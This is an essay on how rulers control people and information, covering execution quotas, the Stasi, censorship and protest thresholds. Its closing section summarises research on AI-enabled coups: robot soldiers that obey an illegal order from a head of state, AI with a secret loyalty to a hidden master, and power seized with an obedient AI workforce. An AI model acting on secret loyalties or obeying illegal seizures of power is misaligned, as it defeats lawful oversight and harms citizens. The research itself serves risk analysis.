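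Rulers can also choose between targeted violence against particular people, for what they have done or seem to be planning, and indiscriminate violence against anyone who lives in a certain village or belongs to a certain group. Targeting gives everyone else a reason to obey, because people who stay out of politics can expect to be left alone. If soldiers may burn the village whatever its people do, a young man could be safer joining the rebels. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas made this argument about civil wars in 2006. He added that targeting depends on civilian informers, who come forward mostly where one side is strong enough to protect them from revenge.

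### Why new rulers know so little

A ruler who has just won usually lacks this information. The old secret police may have burned their files, and he has little reason to trust the officers who stayed. His own men may come from another region. Some of the people who offer him names will be settling quarrels over land or debts. After their victory, Communist officials in China's Hubei province reported that they had wrongly freed many former Nationalists. They also blamed themselves for missing the political motives of people who robbed trains and warehouses for grain, though some of the robbers were probably just hungry.

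The winner may also have little time to learn about the population. Liu (2025) reports in *Varieties of insecurity and rebel–civilian ties across time* that 15 of 20 victorious rebel movements in sub-Saharan Africa faced armed rivals within two years of taking power. Movements that governed villages during the war have an advantage because they already know people who will talk to them. In Uganda, for example, Museveni's village councils helped deliver development after 1986 and also passed information to the ruling party (Liu, *Coercive Legacies*).

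### The power of the people who watch

An agency that looks for plots learns things the ruler doesn't know. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) points out that some officials can tell better than their superiors which protests they cannot control, which gives them a chance to defy orders. An officer who would rather not attack a crowd can report that it was too big to disperse, and superiors in the capital may have no way to check.

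Dragu and Przeworski built a formal model of this problem, in which a security agent can exploit his position through "politics" or "corruption". Politics means using his influence to take a larger share of what the ruler gets from power, perhaps by demanding a bigger budget or a say in appointments. Corruption means making money in ways that cost the ruler nothing directly.

In Dragu and Przeworski's model, the ruler and the agent both do better, and the ruler is more likely to stay in power, when the agent's only option is politics than when he can choose between politics and corruption. Dragu and Przeworski conclude that opportunities for corruption distort the incentives of the agencies meant to find threats. An officer who lives off smugglers may care more about the smuggling than about the opposition. Mexico's political police, the Federal Security Directorate, became so entangled with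 drug traffickers that the government dissolved it in 1985.

Ambitious security chiefs are dangerous too. In 1964 the head of the KGB, Vladimir Semichastny, helped Khrushchev's colleagues remove Khrushchev from power. Ambition and corruption often occur together, because an officer with political influence can use it to protect his business. The model is most useful as a warning against assuming that a ruler can safely pay his secret police by letting them steal.

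### Registers, ration cards and neighbours

Much of the work of controlling a population is clerical. A register records where everyone lives, and an identity document links each person to their entry. Residence permits make it easier to spot people who are outside the place where they are allowed to live. If food is rationed and ration cards are valid only where the holder is registered, people who leave without permission may go hungry.

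The Soviet government introduced internal passports in December 1932, during a famine. City residents received them and had to register an address with the police. Most collective farmers got none until the 1970s, so they couldn't legally move to a city. In January 1933 Stalin and his prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, ordered the police to stop peasants leaving Ukraine and the neighbouring Kuban region in search of food. By mid-March the police had caught about 220,000 people and sent most of them home. China adopted a similar system of household registration in 1958. Grain rations in the cities depended on registration, so a villager who moved to a city without permission had no legal right to a ration.

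Paper records go out of date, and people forge them or bribe clerks. Neighbourhood committees can compare the records with what happens on the street. Castro founded the Committees for the Defence of the Revolution in September 1960, and they soon covered most of Cuba's city blocks. Members noted strangers and unusual visitors. They also organised vaccinations and blood donations, which gave them a good reason to knock on every door and made it awkward for residents to turn them away.

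Democracies also use these tools. Germany and Japan require residents to register their addresses, and Britain rationed food until 1954. The tools become political controls when the police can decide who may live where or who may eat, and no court can overrule them. Even then, a government needs informers to learn what people say in private, because a register doesn't record it.

### China's execution quotas

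In October 1950, two days after deciding to fight in Korea, the Chinese leadership ordered a campaign to suppress counter-revolutionaries. Mao told the minister of public security, Luo Ruiqing, that the war was a unique opportunity, because the tension would silence people who objected to mass executions. Many local officials were slow to act because they were busy restoring the economy and knew from earlier campaigns that the party might later punish them for going too far.

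In February 1951 the Chinese Communist leadership set a secret quota of one execution per thousand people, starting with about half that number. The rate was to be lower in the cities and higher in regions the Communists had captured recently. Mao wrote that Beijing, with two million people, had executed 700 and would execute 700 more, a total of 0.7 per thousand.

No known document explains why the leadership chose one per thousand. In 1926 Mao had estimated, without giving a source, that big landlords and their families made up about one per thousand of China's rural population, and he called them the source of all counter-revolution. In 1953 the Vietnamese Communists, who had Chinese advisers, set the same ratio for executions in their land reform. It's very unlikely that the two parties had each counted their real enemies and reached the same figure.

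The quota set how many people officials were to kill, but not which people. Some officials sentenced people to death for things they had done years earlier, or treated ordinary criminals as political ones. When Hubei later reviewed 382 executions in a sample of 88 townships, it found that 63 of the dead, about one in six, had not committed crimes that deserved death.

Many local officials also found that executions made the rest of their work easier, because frightened people paid their taxes and handed over their grain. The security agents here were mostly party officials rather than secret policemen, but they had aims of their own, which is the problem Dragu and Przeworski describe. In April 1951 the leadership told officials in eastern Sichuan to hand the power to order executions back to the province by the 15th, and the officials executed 6,000 people in the last six days before the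 deadline.

Mao then began to use the quota as a limit. From June, only provincial authorities could approve death sentences, and the leadership ordered a pause in arrests and executions until October. It planned 100,000 more executions for October 1951 through the end of 1952, but officials had carried out at least 220,000 by early 1953.

In January 1954, Xu Zirong, the deputy minister of public security, reported an official toll of more than 712,000 executions, according to China Unofficial Archives. China had roughly 550 million people, so the quota of one per thousand allowed for about 550,000 deaths. The official toll was nearly a third higher, at about 1.3 per thousand. By May 1951, the execution rate was still below one per thousand in sixteen provinces but had reached at least two per thousand in six.

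The real toll was probably higher than the official one. The historian Zhou, who has worked in the archives of Guizhou and Sichuan, found that killings there far exceeded the quota. Frank Dikötter thinks Mao tolerated killing rates of up to three per thousand (Yu, *Mao Zedong set official quota for killing, says historian Frank Dikotter*). The official count also leaves out people who killed themselves or died in custody.

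### East Germany's informers

East Germany's communists had much weaker control at first than they did later. In June 1953 protests spread across the country, and Soviet troops put them down. *A Glimpse of Freedom* (2021) suggests that the regime would arguably have fallen without those troops. It also compares places on either side of the line where the Western and Soviet armies met in 1945. The Western armies soon withdrew and the Soviets took over the whole area. But in 1953, towns and villages that the Western armies had occupied first were about 15 percentage points more likely to have protests than those the Soviets had held from the start. The average likelihood was about 22 per cent.

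The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had failed to foresee the uprising, and its chief lost his job. It grew enormously over the next decades. In 1989 it had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million. About one in every 59 people worked for the Stasi or informed for it.

The ratio overstates how many people were watching the public. The Stasi's staff included an armed regiment of about 11,000 men and the officials who checked passports at the border, and some informers did little more than lend the Stasi a room for meetings. But the informers had ordinary jobs, so they could report on colleagues, friends and sometimes relatives in a way that uniformed police could not. The Stasi needed a huge staff to read and cross-check these reports, and machine surveillance could reduce that need.

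With so much information, the Stasi could be selective. From the 1970s it often secretly damaged its targets' lives instead of putting them on trial, for example by blocking a promotion or spreading rumours of an affair. It called this *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition", which aimed to keep critics too busy with their own troubles to organise. East Germany carried out its last execution in 1981, of a Stasi captain who had planned to defect.

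### Services and soldiers in Zimbabwe

The East German government spent decades building its network, but some rebels already have one when they win. In *Governing After War*, Shelley Liu argues that a victor's wartime ties with civilians determine where it spends money. In a review, political scientist Rangazas explains that victors with strong ties across much of the country can send soldiers to their rivals' strongholds and still afford services for people who support neither side. Victors with weak ties have more hostile territory to police and less money for anything else. Their rivals recruit the people they neglect, and war is more likely to return.

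ZANU had strong ties in eastern Zimbabwe. The civilians who helped its guerrillas belonged to village committees of older people or to groups of youths known as *mujibas*. Villagers had to attend all-night political meetings, where the *mujibas* pointed out suspected "sellouts" for the guerrillas to punish.

This network helped ZANU win the early 1980 election. The ceasefire required ZANU's fighters to report to camps, but observers estimated that more than a quarter stayed away while *mujibas* took their places. Those who stayed away went back to the villages to campaign and kept the rival liberation movement, ZAPU, out of many of them. ZANU took between 80 and 87 per cent of the vote in its four stronghold provinces. In two other provinces, Mashonaland West and Midlands, it won 72 and 60 per cent, less than expected from their ethnic make-up.

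The new government had promised schools, clinics and land but could not pay for them all. It asked villagers in its strongholds to meet some of their own needs. The wartime committees handed out aid and organised the work, and rural women served as health workers for a small stipend or for nothing. Liu argues that this kept supporters fairly content while the government spent heavily on security in Matabeleland, the western region where ZAPU was strong.

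Some former ZAPU fighters rebelled at an army barracks in 1981, and in 1982 the government found weapons on farms that belonged to ZAPU. From 1983 to 1986 the army's Fifth Brigade killed an estimated 20,000 civilians in Matabeleland. The brigade treated people as rebel supporters because they belonged to the same ethnic group as the rebels. The government had no village network there to tell it who was helping the rebels, which may partly explain why the violence was indiscriminate. But the government also wanted to break ZAPU as a party, so better information might not have stopped the killing.

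Decades later, political intimidation is worst in ZANU's wartime strongholds. Liu attributes this to the party's supporters there, who know their neighbours well enough to identify critics and can discourage a protest before it starts. Because the guerrillas may have chosen districts that were already unusual, Liu also uses the movement of ZANU's bases in 1975, when Mozambique became independent and the guerrillas gained a long border to cross. This move had little to do with what particular villages were like. The results are similar, though Liu acknowledges that this method also has weaknesses.

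### Does repression work?

Repression can produce quiet, but frightened people hide what they think (political scientists call this preference falsification), so quiet is poor evidence of loyalty. According to Tufts University's *China*, some Chinese Communist Party leaders conceded that the killings during land reform had alienated people, while others thought that terror had pacified the countryside. To determine the effects of repression, researchers need to compare places that suffered more of it with similar places that suffered less.

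*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) estimates how Stasi informers affected trust in East Germany. The Stasi may have recruited more informers where it expected trouble, so the paper compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a regional border. Each regional Stasi office had its own approach to recruiting, so these neighbours could have quite different numbers of informers just because of the border. Counties with more informers had lower trust in other people and in institutions long after Germany reunited in 1990.

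The spying also did economic and political damage. IZA's *The Long Shadow of Stasi Spying*, a summary of an earlier version of the research, reports fewer self-employed people, fewer patents and higher unemployment in counties with more informers. It estimates that without any spying, election turnout would have been 1.8 percentage points higher. Some of the distrust may date from after 1991, when Germans gained the right to read their Stasi files and many learned which friends had reported on them.

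East Germany's surveillance made it harder for people to organise because it weakened their trust in one another, but it did not save the regime. The Leipzig march of October 1989 went ahead despite the informers in the crowd, which was so large that people could join without trusting a neighbour with a secret.

Mass violence leaves a different legacy. In *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty*, Rozenas and Zhukov (2019) traced local political behaviour over eight decades in Ukraine, where more than three million people starved between 1932 and 1934 as Stalin's government seized grain and punished whole communities. Simply comparing places that suffered more with those that suffered less could mislead here too, because the government may have treated disloyal places more harshly. *The Political-Economic Causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33* finds that deaths rose with the share of ethnic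 Ukrainians in a district, and attributes this to policy. Rozenas and Zhukov therefore used differences in the weather, which made the famine worse in some places for reasons unrelated to politics.

Communities that suffered more from the famine behaved more loyally towards Moscow as long as Moscow could credibly punish them. When that threat faded, they opposed Moscow more than other communities did. The method assumes that the weather in those years affected later politics only through the famine, which nobody can fully prove. But the reversal is hard to explain if the famine had either permanently crushed these communities or won them over.

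Matabeleland seems to have followed a similar course. ZAPU merged with the ruling party in 1987, the year after the massacres ended. When a strong new opposition party appeared in 1999, Matabeleland voted heavily for it.

The effects of the Stasi outlasted it, while obedience in Ukraine faded as Moscow lost power. One possible reason is that informers damage relations between neighbours, which a change of government does not repair, whereas a massacre makes people afraid of the state, and they no longer have reason to be once it collapses.

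Repression can also turn protest into war. *When Rebels Win* (Thaler, 2026) describes how security forces shot, jailed and tortured Syrians who began protesting in 2011. Activists tried to keep the movement mostly peaceful, but some took up arms as the repression went on. The civil war that followed lasted more than a decade and ended when Assad fled.

Formal models suggest some reasons why repression backfires in some places and not others. Gehlbach and colleagues describe one in which repression makes protest rarer but more dangerous to the regime, because others can infer that anyone who marches despite the risk strongly opposes it. In a model by Shadmehr and Boleslavsky, bystanders do not know whether the activists' demands would be good for the public, and decide whether to join them after seeing the government's response. Attacking activists whom bystanders consider reasonable is therefore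 riskier for a government than attacking extremists.

The effect of repression also depends on why people rebel. Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr show that repression has a weaker effect when people rebel for material rewards, because each person who drops out leaves a larger share for the rest. It reduces the number of rebels more when their motives are psychological, since those who remain don't get a larger reward when others drop out. Studies that ignore motives can therefore overstate how effective repression generally is.

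A ruler's strength also affects whether he relies on prevention. In *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush 2019), rulers who can suppress all political activity do so, while those with moderate strength may let opponents compete openly, even at the risk of conflict. Assad was between the two in 2011. He was strong enough to kill protesters in any city but not to hold every city at once.

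Iran's rulers had more success in January 2026, at least at first. Protests spread across the country, and the security forces probably killed thousands of people, although an internet shutdown made the number hard to establish. Thaler thinks the protesters' grievances were so varied that a lasting national movement or an insurgency would be difficult to form. Secularists, moderate Islamists and ethnic minorities all wanted different things. Decades of preventive repression probably made these groups harder to unite, because the people who might have done it were in prison, in exile or dead.

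## Controlling what people know and what the ruler knows

Iran's present rulers owe their power to a revolution that almost nobody expected. Kuran (1989) collects examples of these misjudgements in *Sparks and prairie fires*. In September 1977, sixteen months before the shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In June 1978 the shah still thought the demonstrators came from a fanatical fringe. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would suppress the unrest.

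They were wrong largely because many Iranians had hidden how much they disliked the shah. A ruler therefore has to think about what people know of events, what they believe others think, and what information reaches him. Closing a newspaper, as the Bolshevik press decree allowed, affects all three. Readers don't hear about a strike or find out how many others sympathise with it, and the ruler loses a source of news about both.

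### Thresholds

Kuran's explanation rests on preference falsification of this kind. In his model, each person chooses whether to back the government or the opposition in public. One ordinary citizen can't change the outcome, so he considers only what the choice will do to him. He joins the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

Here S is the share of society that he expects to back the opposition, with influential people counting for more. F is the reward for siding with the opposition and f is the reward for siding with the government, and each rises with that side's support. His private view, x, runs from 0 for a firm supporter of the government to 1 for a firm opponent. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as his public position gets closer to his private one. When S rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks. The people who most dislike the government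 switch first, and each switch raises S for everyone else.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes an earlier, simpler version of this chain reaction. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before he will. Suppose ten people are in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 protests first. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten are protesting.

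Suppose the person with a threshold of 1 is slightly more cautious and has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still protests, but everyone else is waiting to see at least two people protest, so nobody joins. A third crowd, in which everyone has a threshold of 1, is much more willing to protest than either of the others, but no protest starts because nobody will go first.

| Thresholds of the ten people | Average threshold | Number who protest |
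|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

Granovetter writes the general rule as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]. (This F is unrelated to Kuran's.) Here r(t) is the share of people protesting now, and F[r(t)] is the share whose thresholds are no higher than r(t). These people will all be protesting in the next round. The process stops when the share protesting no longer changes.

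Private discontent is therefore a poor guide to whether people will revolt. The model also implies that a ruler can survive without making anyone happier if he stops people from finding out who else would act. If the police remove the person with a threshold of 0 from the first crowd before anyone notices him, the other nine stay quiet.

Real people don't follow their thresholds this exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between crowds. In the second crowd, for example, someone with a threshold of 2 might join after seeing only one protester, which would restart the chain. So a ruler can't rely on a single gap in the thresholds to protect him.

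The winner of a revolution has watched his predecessor's support collapse in this way. Kuran suggests this is a major reason revolutionary governments turn to repression and indoctrination, even against people who risked their lives for the revolution. These governments fear that a small opposition movement, if tolerated, would soon be too big to stop.

Protest can also change what people think of the government. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by Susanne Lohmann in which citizens treat the size of a protest as evidence of how incompetent or vulnerable the regime is. In another model, by Adam Meirowitz and Joshua Tucker, people who have seen several revolutions produce bad governments conclude that the next one would be no better, so they stay home. A ruler may therefore gain from persuading people that any government would be corrupt, including his own.

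### What Chinese censors removed

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, studied what Chinese censors try to stop. In the first half of 2011, their software copied posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before the censors could remove them, then checked later which had disappeared. It collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. The censors worked largely by hand but still removed most of what they objected to within a day. AI could now do much of that work.

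Censors deleted about 13 per cent of all posts. They deleted 24 per cent of posts on the topics the researchers had rated most politically sensitive, and 16 or 17 per cent on the rest of the chosen topics. Deletion rates differed much more between topics when discussion suddenly surged. If the surge was about an event that might bring people together offline, such as a riot or the arrest of someone who had organised protests, the share of posts deleted rose by an average of 27 percentage points. If it was about government policy or other news, the share fell slightly.

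Censors deleted posts with little regard to whether they supported or attacked the government. On a local website, they deleted every post in favour of the environmental campaigner Chen Fei, probably because he had a record of organising people, even though the central government supported him. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a false rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation caused a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province. Censors removed much of the discussion, although the rumour had nothing to do with the state.

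*Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts this explanation with the view of other researchers, who think that the party mainly bans news that threatens its legitimacy. *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) also re-examined the claim that censors tolerate criticism. One reason for caution is that Chinese governments sometimes ask for public comments on a policy, and censors may be more lenient towards complaints that officials have invited. The software also missed anything that websites blocked before publication and anything people were too afraid to write. The data are from 2011, before Xi Jinping tightened control over the media. The evidence that censors target collective action is therefore stronger than the evidence that people could criticise the state freely.

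### Propaganda that doesn't persuade

Many viewers dislike or ridicule China's main evening television news programme. Huang (2015) argues that such propaganda can still work as a display of strength, because only a government with a lot of money and organisation could impose it on a whole country. Among the Chinese university students he studied, those with more exposure to political education were no more satisfied with the system of government, but they were more likely to think the state was strong and less willing to take part in dissent.

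Students with more exposure may also have differed in other ways, so Huang, in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, tested the idea with an experiment in April 2016. He recruited 598 people online and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read a fawning poem about Xi's visit to state media offices. Another read an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticised Xi. A third read a claim that 95 per cent of overseas viewers were satisfied with a widely mocked television gala, and the fourth read no propaganda.

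Overall, the people who read propaganda thought worse of their country and were more interested in moving abroad, but their willingness to protest was about 7 points lower on a scale of 0 to 100. The gala report, the blandest of the three texts, had no clear effect on opinions, but its readers also seemed less willing to protest.

Participants probably weren't falsifying their preferences by hiding a willingness to protest, because people frightened enough to do that would likely have hidden their lower opinion of the government too. A bigger weakness is that Huang asked about protest straight after the reading, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

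Propaganda may also affect what people think others believe. Huang and Cruz (2022), in *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest*, suggest that this can control dissent better than trying to change each person's own views. Someone who laughs at a propaganda poem may still worry that his neighbours believe it, and then he will not expect them to join him in a protest.

### Uncensored internet for students in Beijing

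In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested whether giving people a way around censorship has a large effect, as it should if censorship works only by keeping information from people who want it. They studied 1,800 university students in Beijing, randomly assigning some to a control group whose internet stayed censored and giving the rest free tools to bypass the censorship for 18 months. For four months, they also encouraged some of the students who had the tools to visit blocked Western news sites, partly by paying them a few dollars for correct answers to questions about current events.

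Access alone changed very little. Nearly half the students never used the tools, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites. The students who had received encouragement kept reading after it ended. Chinese media barely mentioned the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution. Around that date, these students spent an average of nine minutes on the *New York Times* website, while students who had only the tools spent about two, according to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019). By the end, about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students were paying for uncensored access themselves.

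These students knew more about events the censors had hidden, trusted the government less and were more pessimistic about the economy. Chen and Yang ranked all the students on a combined scale of knowledge, attitudes and planned behaviour. Access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th. These students were more likely to plan to attend graduate school abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest.

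One explanation, based on the threshold model, is that the students had learned about events but had no new reason to think that other people would join them in a protest. They also passed on little of what they learned. If one student read about a sensitive event, her roommate was about 13 percentage points more likely to answer a question on it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that the censorship could survive even if many more students had free access, because so few would use it to read the news. But if every student had also received the encouragement, the information would have spread through the whole student population. These were students at elite universities, so the figures may not apply to other Chinese people.

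### Manipulation and open violence

Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue in *Informational Autocrats* (2019) and *Spin Dictators* (2022) that many modern autocrats rely more on manipulating information than on open violence. These rulers try to convince the public that they govern well. They hold elections they expect to win and tolerate a few small critical newspapers. They prefer to sue or bribe opponents rather than kill them, because public killings would suggest that they are less popular than they claim.

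In Peru in the 1990s, President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept detailed records of the bribes he paid. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido studied these records in 2004 and found that he typically paid the owner of a television channel about a hundred times as much as he paid a politician.

Guriev and Treisman classify about 60 per cent of the dictators who took power in the 1970s as ruling mainly by fear, but fewer than 10 per cent of those who took power in the 2000s. The share ruling mainly by manipulation rose from 13 per cent to 53 per cent.

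The main objection to Guriev and Treisman's argument is that open violence has returned. Police in Belarus arrested tens of thousands of people after the disputed election of 2020. In March 2022 Russia introduced prison sentences of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about its army, and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Guriev and Treisman accept that Vladimir Putin, once one of their main examples, has gone back to ruling by fear. Their figures may still be right about how rulers behaved in the 2000s, but the shift away from open violence was evidently reversible. Grouping rulers by the decade they took power can also miss later changes in how they rule.

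The theory is also a better fit for elected leaders who dismantle checks on their power than for the winners of wars. A faction that has fought its way to the capital has already shown that it will kill, so it has less to gain by pretending otherwise.

### What fear hides from the ruler

People who hide their opinions from their neighbours also hide them from the ruler. The more people fear a ruler, the less truth they tell him, so he can't distinguish loyal subjects from frightened ones. Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). Censorship makes the problem worse by removing newspapers that might have corrected his officials' reports. Egorov and Sonin think in *Authoritarian Institutions* (2024) that dictators end up in an "informational vacuum" almost as a rule, surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates.

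China's Great Leap Forward shows how deadly this can be. In 1957 the party had punished hundreds of thousands of people as "rightists", many of them for criticism it had invited. The next year, when Mao tried to transform the economy by moving peasants into huge communes, local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced that China had grown 375 million tonnes of grain in 1958, but the true figure was about 200 million. Because the state based its demands for grain on the reported harvests, it took food that villagers needed to survive.

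In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the exaggeration in a private letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against officials who shared his doubts, which gave other officials more reason to lie. The 1959 harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, but the state took roughly 40 per cent of it and kept exporting grain. In Xinyang, a prefecture in central China where about a million people died, the post office seized some 12,000 letters asking for help, according to Yang Jisheng's history of the famine, *Tombstone*. Most estimates of the national death toll range from 15 million to 45 million.

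By early 1959 Mao knew that many of the figures were false, and that spring he told officials to stop boasting. But he also believed reports that peasants were hiding grain, so he could take an empty storehouse as evidence of theft. False reports help to explain why the state took too much grain at first, but they don't excuse what Mao did after Peng's warning.

Rulers can partly get around the problem. Gehlbach and colleagues cite a model by Peter Lorentzen in which small local protests help a regime by giving it information that is hard to get without free media or competitive elections. A ruler who allows complaints but stops people from organising may learn where officials are failing without much risk of revolt. King and colleagues found roughly this approach in China.

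Even accurate information helps only if the ruler is willing to believe it. In 1989 the Stasi was sending East Germany's leaders gloomy reports about the public mood. Erich Honecker, who led the country until that October, said after his fall that he had paid the reports little attention because he could find the same things in the Western press.

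## Whether AI could replace the people a ruler depends on

Honecker could ignore the Stasi's reports, but he could not rule without the Stasi, soldiers, officials and factory workers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a ruler do without such people. Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the paper. The paper is mainly about how a small group might seize power, even in an established democracy, but much of the argument also applies to a faction that has already won.

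### The argument

The argument starts from the claim that nobody can rule alone, which Svolik also makes. Large projects in particular need many willing people. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak to build the first atomic bombs. Followers can also refuse orders, as the KGB's Alpha unit did in 1991.

The next premise is that AI could do the work of the people a ruler depends on. Davidson and his co-authors mean systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons and planning strategy, along with robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. They are not referring to the AI of 2025.

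They estimate the size of such a workforce by dividing an AI company's computing power by a human brain's. By 2030, the largest AI company might have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used its computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run a million to ten billion copies at once. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours in a year, almost five times as many as an American worker does, so the copies could do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people.

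About 20 million people worldwide work full time in research and development. The low estimate of the AI workforce is a quarter of that number and the high one is 2,500 times as large, so the calculation hardly narrows down its size. The calculation also assumes that AI will match the brain's efficiency, which many sceptics doubt. Forecasts of when AI might replace people also vary widely. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave even odds that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and even odds of it automating all human occupations by 2116. Because the two questions are so similar, the gap between the answers is a reason not to put much confidence in either date.

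The argument also requires the AI to be obedient. A ruler has to keep earning the support of human followers, who can change their minds. Davidson and colleagues think developers could build an AI workforce that always obeys one person or a small group.

Finally, the best systems might be available to only a few people. If everyone had them, a ruler's opponents could use them too. Limited access matters most before anyone has an army of machines, because once a ruler has one, opponents with equally good software would still lack weapons.

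### Loyalty to an office-holder

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors. The first is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. They don't expect this by default, because the public and the courts would press for military and government systems that follow the law. But leaders have real authority and reasons to want obedient systems, even if they never plan to seize power.

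In one imagined scenario, an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival country is threatening war. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. The robots later obey an illegal order from the head of state. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson says that current American law might allow robots that simply follow the president's instructions as commander-in-chief. American soldiers, by contrast, are strongly attached to the constitution and expect their comrades to be too.

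It's also hard to specify what an AI system should do when authorities disagree about the law, as they often do in a constitutional crisis. The system may know less about the situation than a soldier would, and its owners could give it false information. Davidson and colleagues think an army is unlikely to buy AI trained to take part in a coup and more likely to buy AI with no training for that situation, so even the ruler might not know in advance whose orders it would follow.

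### Secret loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty would be like a human spy inside the institution that uses it. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely beneficiary is a senior executive at a leading AI company, but it could also be an official or a foreign government. Such a system could do more damage than one spy because an institution might run thousands of copies of it.

A secretly loyal AI system would use its own judgement to serve its real master, even in situations that nobody had foreseen, whereas a backdoor changes a system's behaviour only in a few situations chosen in advance. A secret loyalty is also intentional, unlike the hidden goals that AI safety researchers worry systems could develop by accident.

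Researchers have trained AI systems to conceal their aims in experiments, but Davidson and colleagues describe that deception as basic and easy to discover. In 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. They expect it to become easier as AI takes over AI development and fewer people see what is happening. Detection methods will probably improve too. Detection therefore depends largely on whether outside auditors have AI as good as the developer's and enough access to use it.

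### Exclusive access to the best systems

The last risk factor is that a few people might control much better AI than everyone else. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. The cost of developing the most advanced models was rising by a factor of about 2.5 each year, so fewer and fewer organisations could afford to develop them.

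However, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by a factor of three each year, so poorer competitors could often match the leaders a year or two later. More than twenty groups had trained expensive models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades. 80,000 Hours adds that commercial competition could keep giving ordinary customers better models.

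A delay of a year or two might matter far more if AI began to improve itself. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that AI would make three years' worth of progress in the first four months after fully automating its own research. A company with a four-month lead could then be as far ahead as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, which came out about three years earlier and could write little more than short passages of plausible text. The estimate is one researcher's judgement, since nobody has observed AI improving itself without people.

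Access to new models could also narrow inside an AI company. In 2025, many employees at AI companies could use new models months before the public. If AI replaced most of those employees, perhaps only a few executives or officials would still have early access.

### Seizing power and holding it

Someone who seizes power needs other people to stay out of the way for a few days, but to keep power they need people to work for years. On AXRP, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with how it ran the country. He argues that powerful enough AI could have replaced the people who would not cooperate.

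Davidson and colleagues think that a new ruler could eventually replace even his closest allies with AI. In the coalition model, he would become the man with a strength of 8 whom the others cannot expel. In Boix and Svolik's example, governing takes 60 per cent of all the power in a country, so a ruler whose AI workforce raised his own share above that would need no allies.

A faction that has already won would benefit most from AI that is openly loyal to its leader. It has little need to hide this loyalty, because it can order its forces to use such AI. It can also pass laws that keep the best systems from its rivals. Secret loyalties are mainly a danger to the faction, since its AI may secretly serve an ally, a supplier or a foreign state.

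Replacing people would be risky, because soldiers who are about to lose their jobs are still armed. De Bruin found that creating new forces raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, which suggests that an army might attempt one before the machines were ready. On the other hand, buying drones looks like ordinary modernisation, and in Svolik's model allies let ambiguous steps of this kind pass until they are too weak to resist.

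Most winners of civil wars also have no AI industry. The Taliban, for example, would have to obtain advanced AI from foreign suppliers, who could refuse to update or repair it. That would leave the Taliban as dependent on those suppliers as communist Eastern Europe was on Moscow. The argument is therefore strongest for a victor in the United States or China, where the leading developers are, and much weaker for one in the countries where civil wars usually happen.

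### What loyal machines would change in a coup

Loyal machines might also protect a ruler from coups, or help someone else carry one out. Singh's account of why coups succeed, in *Seizing Power*, helps explain both possibilities. He assembled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants, and closely studied ten coups in Ghana.

According to a review in War on the Rocks, Singh treats coups as coordination games, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. He rejects the common views of coups as battles or as violent elections. Most officers don't want to fight their own comrades, and they want to be on the winning side. Each officer is therefore safest accepting whichever side he expects the others to accept, so they may all obey a president they all dislike. Officers also have to decide quickly and with little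 information, and a wrong choice can be extremely dangerous, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*.

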